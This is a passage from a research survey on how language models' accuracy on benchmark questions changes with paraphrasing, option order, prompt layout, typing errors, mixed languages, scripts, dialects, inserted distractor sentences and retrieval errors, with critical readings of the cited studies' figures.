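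The last row uses ParaEval, the method Janeiro and colleagues propose. Claude Opus 4.6 writes up to five paraphrases of each option. If aᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the original text of option i and aᵢ⁽¹⁾ to aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ are its paraphrases, the option's score is that of its most probable wording:

sᵢ = the highest of log P(aᵢ⁽⁰⁾ | q), log P(aᵢ⁽¹⁾ | q), …, log P(aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ | q).

The model's answer is the option with the highest sᵢ. In one ecology question, the English model gave the wrong option "mutualism" a log-probability of −3.6 and the correct option "parasite-host" −4.2. "Parasitism", a paraphrase of the correct option, scored −0.5, which changed the model's answer to the correct one.

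Paraphrasing can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In another question, the model correctly preferred "They slow down" (−9.9) to "They speed up" (−12.5). When the options became "Their speed decreases" (−8.2) and "Their speed increases" (−8.1), it narrowly preferred the second, which is wrong. The original wording had apparently helped it answer correctly. In English, 102 answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In Spanish, 126 changed from wrong to right and 124 from right to wrong, so the gap between the two languages closed mainly because the English score fell.

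With ParaEval, the gap between the English and Spanish models shrank to about half a point or less on all four tests and at all three model sizes, up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, for example, it fell from 3.8 to 0.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter models.

A control experiment supports the view that wording caused these gaps. Janeiro and colleagues trained another English model on text translated into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept the content. On the original ARC-Easy, this model scored 2.3 points below the ordinary English model. ParaEval reduced the difference to 0.1 points. On HellaSwag, ParaEval turned the model's 4.4-point deficit into a 1.3-point lead.

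The results depend on some of the choices behind the method:

- **Paraphraser.** With Gemini's paraphrases instead of Claude's, the HellaSwag gap between the 8-billion-parameter models fell only from 1.6 to 1.5 points.
- **Length.** When the scores were adjusted for the length of the options, the ARC-Easy gap fell from 4.3 to 2.5 points instead of closing.
- **Best or average wording.** When each option received the average score of its wordings, the ARC-Easy gap grew to 4.8 points.

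Janeiro and colleagues choose the best wording because they want to know whether the model has the knowledge in any form. The average across wordings is closer to a measure of robustness, since it falls when a model handles only some wordings well. ParaEval therefore removes the effect of wording when comparing models, but a high score doesn't mean that a model handles different wordings well.

ParaEval reduced the average gap between English and Spanish from 5.6 to 4.3 points across four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. These models did not learn the same content in both languages, so the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in ability. It may also come from translation or from good phrasings that the five paraphrases missed.

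A similar method helps with written answers. Janeiro and colleagues expanded the list of accepted answers and gave each model five examples in its own language. On Natural Questions, a test built from search queries, the gap between the smallest models fell from 2.2 points to almost zero. On TriviaQA, a quiz test, it fell from 6.1 points to 4.4. They changed the examples and the answer list together, so it is unknown how much of each drop came from wording.

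### Why every option needs paraphrases

Before applying ParaEval in full, Janeiro and colleagues paraphrased only the correct option. The smallest English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about eight points, and they took this as evidence that many of its errors came from unfamiliar phrasing.

However, the procedure is biased towards the correct option. The original wording remains among the candidates, so the correct option's best score can rise but not fall, while the wrong options keep their old scores. Accuracy therefore cannot fall, regardless of the model's ability.

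When the highest-scoring wording decides the answer, giving some options more wordings than others can change accuracy a lot, even if the model scores at random. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives every wording an independent random score from the same distribution. If the correct option has six wordings and each wrong option has one, the correct option has the highest of the nine scores 6/9 of the time, or 67%. If the correct option has one wording and each wrong option has six, it has the highest score 1/19 of the time, or about 5%. If every option has six, it has the highest score 6/24 of the time, or 25%, as expected from guessing.

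The results on MMLU come close to this pattern, even though real scores aren't independent, since paraphrases of one option resemble each other. The smallest English model scored 33.3% on the original options. With paraphrases of only the correct option, it scored 62.5%, or 70.5% when Gemini wrote them. When Claude paraphrased every option, the model scored 34.0%. Almost all of the apparent gain came from giving the correct option more chances than the others.

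## Layout, option order and typing errors

A question can keep every word and still reach the model in a different form. The table shows one multiple-choice item in three layouts.

| Layout | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Letters | Question: What is the capital of Australia? A. Sydney B. Canberra C. Melbourne D. Perth Answer: |
| Numbers and other separators | QUESTION - What is the capital of Australia? :: (1) Sydney :: (2) Canberra :: (3) Melbourne :: (4) Perth :: ANSWER - |
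| New order | Question: What is the capital of Australia? A. Perth B. Melbourne C. Sydney D. Canberra Answer: |

The answer is Canberra each time, but the label the model must produce changes from B to 2 to D. A model may favour some labels whatever they stand for, because each letter has its own probability before the options are taken into account. It may also favour a position in the list, such as the first or last. Separators matter because they change the tokens. Many models store a word together with the space before it, so adding a space after "Answer:" at the end of a prompt changes which tokens are likely to come next. The scoring program can also count a right answer as wrong if it looks for a letter and the model writes "Canberra", much as a script misread French numbers on MGSM.

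### Why the order of the options matters

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same position. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% with the correct answers all at A and 41.2% with them all at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%). With the correct answers at A, LLaMA-30B scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it was 14 points behind on the original test.

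To separate the effect of the letters from that of position, they ran two further experiments. In one they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the third option, and in the other they removed them. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of a model's accuracies on questions whose answers were A, B, C and D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points originally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They conclude that the letters are the main cause of the unevenness. However, without letters GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option, so the way of answering changed as well. Position still had an effect in some models, and for LLaMA-2-70B the unevenness on MMLU grew slightly when the letters were removed.

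Zheng and colleagues describe the bias as a product of two parts:

P(letter) = prior(letter) × belief(option under that letter) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a question has only two options and a model's prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The model slightly favours Canberra, with a belief of 0.55 against 0.45 for Sydney. If Canberra is at A, the products are 0.33 for Canberra and 0.18 for Sydney, and the model is right. If Canberra is at B, they are 0.22 and 0.27, and the model picks Sydney. With a belief of 0.9 in Canberra, it would be right in both orders.

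The formula also gives a way to estimate the prior. If the options are reordered so that each appears once under every letter, the beliefs contribute equally to each letter, and the geometric mean of a letter's probabilities across the orderings is proportional to its prior. Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior on a small share of the questions, then divide the letter probabilities on the remaining questions by it.

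Order should therefore matter most when a model is unsure. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reached the same view from experiments with GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT. The gap between the best and worst orders was larger on tests where the models made more errors. On a logic test with three options, the gap was 13 points for GPT-4 and 74 for InstructGPT.

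These figures are extremes, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best and worst order for each question. A model that guessed at random each time would have a gap of almost 100 points, since across the 24 orders of four options it would nearly always be right at least once and wrong at least once. Shuffling the options once, without looking at the answers, will produce a much smaller change.

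Most of the early work also took the most probable first token as the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared these first-token answers with the answers that instruction-tuned models write out, and concluded that the models are more robust than the first-token results suggest.

In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh (2026) tested Laya, a small model that scores each option instead of writing an answer. They presented 951 questions with the options in several orders, and Laya changed its answer to 25.8% of them. The rate was 0% in Spanish and Portuguese and 89% in Tamil, where its accuracy with three options was only 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Each language had fewer than 31 questions, and language models wrote both the questions and the labels.

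When Laya was given 12 options with identical descriptions, the probability it assigned to each also varied with position, from 4% to 18%. For comparison, Khan and Logesh ran Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model that writes its answers, on three of the easier sets of questions. It changed its answer to at most 2.4% of them, and its accuracy was at least 96.6%. These results fit the formula, but they are little evidence of how such a model behaves on questions that are hard for it.

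### Separators, capitals and numbering

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the layout of prompts while keeping the wording and order the same. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts by changing separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style, and applied it to 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. A model's spread on a task is the difference in performance between its best and worst layouts.

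The best-known result, a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, is the largest across all tasks. The median spread was 7.5 points with ten layouts per task. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56 over 320 layouts. For the open-weight models, the figures come from comparing the probabilities of the valid answers. The spreads were larger when a model had to begin its output with the expected answer, partly because some layouts led it to write something that wasn't a valid option.

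A layout that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that a different layout would put the other model ahead by at least two points. Models remained sensitive to layout even when they were larger, instruction-tuned or given more worked examples.

### Brittlebench

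Those models date from 2023 or earlier. The October 2026 version of Brittlebench applies a wider range of changes to newer models. Romanou and colleagues used six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, LogiQA (logic), MathQA (maths problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). They made 15 changes from the four families described earlier (words, padding, added text and paraphrase), but did not vary the order of the options. The changes to words include removing function words and inserting runs of spaces at random places. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt.

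The table gives accuracy on the original tests and the points lost to the worst change in each family, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Original | Words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
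| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The word family looks worse partly because it contains six changes, while the others contain three each, so it has more chances to include one that causes a large loss. The average loss over its six changes is 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. Claude's 6.5-point loss comes from the random runs of spaces; typing errors lower its score by 4.3 points. The typing errors are also severe, since each word has a 50% chance of being altered.

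GPT-5's original score is below that of Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model, probably because minimal reasoning or some other part of the set-up lowered it. Ten of the twelve changes outside the padding family lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.6 and 5.7 points. One of these ten, spaces around punctuation, lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points. Such similar losses from such different changes suggest a common cause in how those GPT-5 runs were carried out.

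Some of the padding losses probably come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read, because it accepted only an option inside a special tag. When Llama 3.1 8B received worked examples and a prompt padded with quotation marks, its accuracy fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. A model that had only misunderstood the questions would still have scored well above 10.7% by chance.

The same doubt applies to GSM8K, which requires a written answer. Padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. But Faghih and colleagues measured the same model at 94.2% on the original problems, so Brittlebench may have failed to credit many correct answers even before the padding. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points to padding and gained 11.8 from added text.

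The ranking of the six open-weight models changed in 63% of cases, and the size of the change depended on the kind of padding or error. The average correlation with the original ranking was 0.63 for line breaks, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94, so many of the altered rankings may differ from the original by only one such swap, although line breaks and quotation marks caused larger changes on average.

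Romanou and colleagues also tried to reduce the losses. Worked examples made the rankings more stable but often made the losses worse. With them, quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 27.3 points instead of 16.5. When Claude reasoned step by step, its loss on three of the word changes fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points, mostly because it made fewer errors to begin with. Its errors still rose by about a third, from 7.0% to 9.4%, compared with 8.0% to 10.8% without the reasoning. Combining two changes usually did more damage than either alone, with losses of up to 45% for Qwen3 8B on MMLU.

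All the tests are in English. Brittlebench also leaves out the leading models of late 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so it doesn't show whether they still lose six points when the input contains stray spaces.

### Option order in eight languages

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, varied layout and language together. They took 24 questions in eight languages, including Czech, Norwegian and Russian, from the European Values Study, a survey that professionals had already translated. Each question has five answers, usually ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They combined all 120 answer orders with two types of label (letters or numbers) and three prompt endings (nothing, a space or a line break), which gives 5,760 versions of each question across the eight languages.

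These are opinion questions, such as whether work is a duty towards society, so they have no correct answers. The study can show that a model's answer depends on the layout, but not that the layout makes the answer wrong. Models' answers may also change more easily on opinion questions than on factual ones.

The seven most consistent of more than 30 open-weight models were tested on all the questions. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, but its most frequent answer made up only 59% of its replies on average, or 77% after merging the answers into agree, neutral and disagree.

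To compare the causes, Labat and colleagues calculated mutual information, which is how much less uncertain the response R becomes once one knows a feature X of the prompt:

I(R; X) = H(R) − H(R | X),

where H is the entropy in bits. Using the three merged answers, the results for the seven models were:

| Feature of the prompt | Mutual information in bits |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.19–0.35 |
| Order of the answers | 0.21–0.26 |
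| Character at the end | 0.01–0.03 |
| Letters or numbers | 0.01–0.02 |

Language and order clearly matter far more than the other two features. Labat and colleagues add that language matters more than order, but this depends on an adjustment for the number of values each feature can take. In the raw figures, order has the larger effect for four of the seven models. Dividing the replies into 120 small groups would produce about 0.03 bits by chance even if order had no effect, and subtracting that makes language and order nearly equal for those models. A researcher who compares a model's answers in Czech and English using only one option order could therefore easily mistake an effect of order for an effect of language.

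The language of a prompt's fixed labels can also affect scores. Replacing the English labels "Question" and "Answer" with Spanish ones raised the score of Janeiro and colleagues' Spanish model by 1.3 points. That model was trained only on Spanish text, so the effect may differ for a model trained on both languages.

### Noise from keyboards, speech and translation

Simulated errors are only useful if they resemble real ones. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) compared the two for extractive question answering in English. They altered XQuAD's English questions and left the passages clean. They simulated typing errors by replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys in about a quarter of the words. To collect natural typing errors, they had three people retype the questions without seeing what they typed. For speech, people read the questions aloud and Google's speech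 recogniser transcribed them. For translation, Google's software translated XQuAD's professional translations back into English.

| Questions | F1 of BERT | F1 of RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| Typed by people | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| Simulated typing errors | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| Translated from German | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| Spoken by people | 67.1% | 73.6% |

The simulated errors lowered BERT's score by nearly four times as many points as the natural ones, mainly because there were more of them. People got about 7% of the words wrong. This is a reason to treat Brittlebench's typing errors as a stress test rather than an estimate of what users will experience.

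Spoken input lowered performance the most. The speech recogniser left out punctuation and turned a question about a Lama into one about a llama. Removing only the punctuation from clean questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points. The loss from translation depended on the language, and BERT's F1 on questions translated from Thai was only 71.0%. A native speaker examined 100 questions translated from Hindi that BERT got wrong but had answered correctly in the original English. Thirty were acceptable paraphrases, so the translation wasn't to blame for those errors. Some others had changed meaning, such as a question about which market the Grainger Market had replaced, which became a question about which market had replaced it.

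Ravichander and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, question repair, replaces words that occur in the question but not in the passage with the most similar word from the passage. It raised BERT's F1 on typed questions from 81.8% to 82.6% and barely changed it on spoken ones. It also needs a passage, so it can't help with closed-book questions. The second, data augmentation, adds noisy copies of the training questions. Training with simulated speech noise raised F1 on spoken questions from 67.1% to 75.9% and lowered it by less than a point on clean ones. Just adding a question mark to the end of each transcript gave 6.5 of those 8.8 points, so much of BERT's gain from the extra training may have come from learning to handle questions without one.

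### Typing errors on different keyboards

NoiseQA's keyboard was English. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors in 12 languages. It works as follows:

1. It picks words at random, with longer words more likely, and skips numbers so that a maths problem keeps its answer.
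2. It picks a position in the word, usually towards the middle or end.
3. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring key on that language's keyboard, inserts an extra letter, leaves one out or swaps two. It swaps letters only if a trained typist would use different hands for them.

Native speakers judged MulTypo's errors more natural than random ones in every language except Arabic. With errors in 70% of words, Gemma 3 4B solved 38.8% of MGSM's problems when the errors came from MulTypo and 12.0% when they were random. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained errors like MulTypo's.

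They then tested 18 open-weight models: three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with and without instruction tuning. The tasks were two multiple-choice tests (Belebele and MMMLU), maths problems, translation and inference between sentences. Instruction tuning raised scores, but neither it nor extra worked examples made the models more robust. Larger models were more robust in some families. With errors in 10% of the words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%, while the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

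The next table shows each language's loss at the same error rate, as a percentage of the clean score. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Language | Script | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | Latin | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | Latin | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
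| Arabic | Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

On average, the languages in Latin script lost 0.8% with Gemma, 4.3% with Qwen and 5.2% with OLMo. The other five lost between 8% and 9% with each model family. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a familiar script and plenty of training text. They also describe English as the most robust language throughout, but Qwen lost more in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic.

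The amount of training text alone is a poor explanation. Russian has far more text online than Greek, but Gemma and OLMo lost much more in Russian. Part of that difference may come from the choice of tasks. The averages combine whatever tests exist in each language, and MGSM, where typing errors do particular damage, has no Greek version. Question answering is also only one part of the average, so the table can't show how much a Hindi speaker's typing errors affect the answers to factual questions. To show that, researchers would need to report each task separately for the same set of languages.

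MulTypo imitates only typing errors made on physical keyboards. On a phone, people hit different wrong keys, and the software corrects some of the errors, sometimes to the wrong word. MulTypo leaves out Chinese because most people type it by spelling out the sound and choosing a character from a list. A mistake in this process tends to produce a correctly written but wrong word, which is harder to recognise as an error than a misspelling.

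## Mixed languages, other scripts and added sentences

In a code-switched sentence, one language (the matrix language) usually supplies the grammar, and the other (the embedded language) supplies inserted words. In "Australia ki capital kya hai?", Hindi is the matrix language and English supplies the noun "capital". In "What is the rajdhani of Australia?", the roles are reversed.

Bilingual writers can produce natural mixed-language test questions, but slowly. Replacing words in an existing test with translations is quicker. A dictionary is the simplest tool, but it can pick the wrong sense of a word, such as translating "capital" in a question about Australia's capital as "poonji", the Hindi word for financial capital. A language model can take the context into account.

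### Swapping the nouns

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to replace the nouns in English texts with gaps, then fill the gaps with words from a translation. They did this for two question-answering tests, MMLU and Belebele, and for the inference test XNLI. They also put English nouns into texts in other languages. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's average accuracy over the three tests, which was 70% on the original English.

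| Other language | English with its nouns | Other language with English nouns | Other language alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 66% | 66% | 61% |
| Chinese | 67% | 66% | 64% |
| German | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| French | 67% | 68% | 68% |

Foreign nouns lowered the model's score by 3 to 4 points in English, while English nouns raised its score in Arabic and Chinese. Mistral 7B, a weaker model in Arabic, rose from 35% to 48% when the Arabic text contained English nouns. The simplest explanation is that these models handle English best, so every English word makes a text easier for them.

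That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 72B scored 65% on English with French nouns but 68% on French. Either the mixture is harder than either language alone, or Claude's substitutions damaged some of the questions. GPT-4o, rather than bilingual readers, compared the quality of the mixed texts.

Replacing about a fifth of the words at random, without regard to grammar, lowered Llama 70B's score by only 2 to 3 points. Mohamed and colleagues had expected random replacement to do more harm. Nouns probably matter more because they carry much of a question's content.

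Telling the models that the text was mixed lowered Llama 70B's score to between 50% and 64% but raised Qwen 72B's to between 70% and 72%, above its 69% on plain English. The plain English prompt had no such instruction, so the instruction may have helped Qwen for reasons unrelated to the mixing.

### Does denser mixing help?

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeMixQA, a larger test with 1,000 hard factual questions in 16 versions. Twelve versions mix English with another language, from Spanish to Toba Batak, and the other four repeat the Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu mixtures in Latin letters. GPT-5.2 wrote every question in four styles, and native speakers rated 100 sampled questions per language on a scale of 1 to 5.

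| Style | Average score of 11 models | Naturalness | Accuracy of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 16.9 | | |
| Random switches | 14.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Natural switches | 14.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| English grammar | 14.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Other language's grammar | 14.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The paper reports an average loss of about 11% of the original score. The average score fell by only 2.3 points, because most of the models could answer few of the questions in any form. GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, fell from 40.1 to 36.8.

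Winata and colleagues also report that denser mixing was associated with better robustness. One of their measures of density is the share of word boundaries at which the language changes. "Australia ki capital kya hai?" has four boundaries, and the language changes before and after "capital", so its density is 2/4, or 50%. The style with English grammar had the most switches in six of the twelve languages, and it also had the highest average score.

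The evidence that density helps is weak. Almost all the difference between the two grammar styles comes from two models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. Without them, the averages are 13.6 with English grammar and 13.5 with the other language's grammar.

For these two models, the density measure may largely reflect how much English is left in the question. The Japanese mixtures changed language at 30% of word boundaries with English grammar and at 9% with Japanese grammar. One question with Japanese grammar contained no English, and the name of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was also in Japanese characters. GPT-OSS 120B scored 28.5 on the Japanese mixture with English grammar, about the same as on the original English (28.3), but only 17.9 with Japanese grammar. Keeping names in their familiar spelling could explain much of that difference, since restoring original names also helped models in the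 experiments on facts from a single language.

Hindi could have helped separate the two explanations, because its style with Hindi grammar had more switches. GPT-4.1 did better on this denser style in Hindi script (38.6 against 35.7) but worse on it in Latin letters (36.0 against 38.2). Toba Batak was among the most densely mixed languages in every style, but GPT-4.1 had its lowest average on it. The Toba Batak questions scored only 2.5 to 2.7 for accuracy of meaning, so many of them were probably faulty.

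### The same language in another script

Changing the script but not the language can show whether the letters themselves matter. In *CyrillicQA*, Thureck and Rüdian (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 790 English questions from TruthfulQA, each with two options. The model got 91.1% right in normal spelling, 90.5% in the International Phonetic Alphabet and 82.9% in Cyrillic, where "Please select the correct" became "Плиз салэкт да карэкт".

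Thureck and Rüdian suggest that the model may keep knowledge from different scripts partly separate. But the phonetic alphabet did almost no harm, even though it is far rarer than Cyrillic in ordinary text and took nearly twice as many tokens per character. A simpler explanation is that the Cyrillic spelling lost information. For example, it used the same letter for the "th" in "myths" as for an ordinary "t", while the phonetic alphabet kept them apart.

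Speakers of Indian languages often write in Latin letters. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organisation in India. In their sample, 702 of 860 Hindi messages were in Latin letters. The models they tested had to decide whether each message described an emergency, did not, or gave too little information to tell. Like question answering, this task depends on understanding what a user has written.

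People who write in different scripts may ask about different things, so Khullar and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts into both scripts. The models' average score was 5.4 points lower in Latin letters than in native script. Qwen3-80B scored 70.5% on real messages in Latin letters and 78.0% after GPT-4o rewrote them in their native script, close to its 78.2% on messages that users had written in native script.

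Conversion back to native script works only if the converter can work out the intended spelling. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tested translation from Bangla and one other task, neither of which was question answering. Models did worse with Latin letters than with native script in all 19 comparisons. A rule-based converter made many spelling errors and recovered essentially none of the loss. Gemini's translation score was 62.1 from native script, 57.8 from Latin letters and 55.6 from the converted text.

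Romanised text seems to be only a small obstacle for a model trained on enough of it. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) trained encoders from scratch on romanised text, and they performed on average only about 1% worse than encoders trained on native script. Large language models have learned some languages in both scripts, but they appear to process the two differently. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found little overlap between the internal units that respond to native script and those that respond to romanised text, even in models that could translate the romanised text.

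Other studies found that Latin letters did less harm. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a test of implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, uses Latin letters for all its questions, partly because Jaavid Husain and colleagues (2024) had found that models did at least as well with them as with native script. On CodeMixQA, GPT-4.1's scores in the two scripts differed by less than a point in each of the test's four Indian languages. In Bengali, switching to Latin letters lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 17.7 to 11.8 but raised Gemma 3 12B's from 7.4 to 9.7. CodeMixQA's questions are about named people and events, so Latin letters may bring some names closer to the spelling a model knows and offset the difficulty of reading the rest.

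### Dialects

Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic at school but speak regional dialects that differ from it in words and grammar. In *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had translators put 3,135 exam questions into Standard Arabic and five dialects.

| Models | English | Standard Arabic | Average of five dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters | 62.8% | 51.9% | 47.7% |
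| Jais-2-70B, a larger Arabic-English model | 76.2% | 70.7% | 67.2% |

The smaller models scored 10.9 points lower in Standard Arabic than in English, and another 4.2 points lower in the dialects. A test in Standard Arabic alone would therefore detect most of the gap but overestimate how well the models serve people who write in dialect. The larger model had a smaller gap, although a dialect still lowered its score by 3.5 points.

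A dialect's distance from Standard Arabic explains only some of the variation in accuracy. Moroccan shares the fewest words with Standard Arabic and had the lowest average accuracy (45.0%). But Saudi shares the most, and models scored lower on it (48.2%) than on Emirati (49.8%). In-house reviewers rated the Emirati translations lowest for quality and found Saudi words in them, so the translators may also have affected how the dialects ranked. Naming the dialect in the prompt lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average.

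Differences in performance between varieties of a language within one country can be even smaller. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compared models' performance on three question sets in a prestigious and a less prestigious variety of Egyptian Arabic. Models generally did better on the prestigious variety, but often by a small margin.

### A misleading sentence in the passage

Adding a sentence to a passage tests whether a model can ignore text that resembles an answer. The question stays the same, and the answer is still in the passage. Rewording the question tests a different ability, which is recognising the same request in a new form.

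Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021), in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, ran an early multilingual test of this kind on mBERT, using MLQA. Their program built the sentences as follows:

1. It turned an English question into a statement with a gap. "What is the oldest cafe in Paris?" became "___ is the oldest cafe in Paris".
2. It filled the gap with a random name. In some versions it also replaced a name from the question, so that the statement was about somewhere other than Paris.
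3. Translation software put the statement into MLQA's six other languages.
4. The program inserted it at a random place in the passage.

The question, passage and inserted sentence could therefore each be in a different language. In one example, a German question asked for a programming language used to write macros. The passage was in Spanish, and the inserted English sentence named RCA Records, which mBERT gave as its answer.

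The table gives mBERT's average F1 over all combinations of question and passage language.

| Inserted sentence | Names from the question kept | One name changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| In the question's language | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| In English | 17.2% | 27.7% |
| In German | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| In the passage's language | 24.8% | 36.3% |
| In Chinese | 29.5% | 37.8% |

The added sentence lowered performance most when it was in the same language as the question, whatever the language of the passage. English sentences had a larger effect than German or Chinese ones, probably because mBERT had learned the task from English examples. They lowered scores for individual languages by 13.3 to 37 points.

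The second column of scores is the fairer test. If the inserted sentence keeps all the names from the question, the passage contains two competing answers, and only common sense or outside knowledge shows which is false. Two English speakers could nearly always spot the inserted sentence in a sample of English passages, but spotting it is easier than choosing between two plausible names in an unfamiliar subject. If the inserted sentence is about a different city from the one in the question, it doesn't answer the question.

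mBERT is long out of date, but the preference for the question's language has outlasted it. Ki and colleagues found in 2026 that models given two conflicting articles tended to follow the one in the language of the question.

Training on translated data didn't solve the problem. Rosenthal and colleagues translated SQuAD into six languages and trained mBERT on all seven versions, which raised its F1 on unaltered passages from 52.1% to 58.3%. It still scored only 19% or 20% (the paper's tables differ) with a changed name and an added sentence in the question's language. The tables also differ on which scores belong to English sentences, so the paper's claim that this training made Chinese sentences more harmful is doubtful.

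Adding misleading sentences to the training examples helped far more. The model trained on translated data then scored 57.6% on the same test and lost less than a point on unaltered passages. But the same rules produced the misleading sentences for both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning to recognise their style.

### Errors before the model reads anything

In open-domain question answering, a change of form can also make the search fail. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026), mixing languages in the tests lowered the scores of a mainly English retrieval model by about 10 to 15 points. On a task that involved ranking search results, mixing in Japanese cut the model's score from 60.2 to 25.8.

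Ranjbar and Baghbani (2026), in *Robust Multilingual RAG under Query Perturbations*, traced such failures through a whole question-answering system. They wrote 120 questions about 20 films, using Persian and English titles, and made six variants of each question. Most variants changed spelling, spacing or punctuation, and some reworded the question. A retriever that combined word matching with embeddings searched 31,564 film records and passed the top five to Qwen2-7B, which wrote the answer.

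Accuracy fell from 84.2% on the original questions to 72.1% on the variants. The damage depended on which part of the question had changed:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewording or punctuation of the question | 85.2% |
| Persian script or spacing | 77.8% |
| Errors in Persian letters | 71.4% |
| Errors in an English title | 53.1% |

A film title is often only one or two words, so a single missing letter can remove the main clue for the search, while rewording the rest of the question leaves the title intact.

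Of the 201 wrong answers to the variants, 146 came from searches that did not return the right record in the top five. In another 52 cases, the right record was in the top five but not first, usually because the collection held a second record of the same film. In the other three cases, the right record was first.

Some of these failures would have occurred without the change of form, because the system also got 19 of the original questions wrong. With six variants of each question, that would mean 114 wrong answers even if the changes had no effect, so the changes account for a net increase of 87. A better language model could have prevented few of the 146 search failures, since the record the model needed was missing from its input.

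## Training models to answer consistently

Developers can make a model more robust by adding altered copies of the training questions, as with the speech noise in NoiseQA and the misleading sentences that Rosenthal and colleagues used. But ordinary training treats each copy as a separate example, so the model never learns that two inputs are the same question. Other methods use that information by penalising the model for answering variants differently or rewarding it for answering them alike.

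### Consistency as a penalty

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning*, introduced XTUNE, a way of fine-tuning encoders such as XLM-R. It alters the English training examples in four ways:

- Subword sampling splits the same words into different tokens.
- Gaussian noise adds small random amounts to the numbers that represent each token.
- Code-switching replaces random words with translations from bilingual dictionaries.
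- Machine translation converts the whole example into another language.

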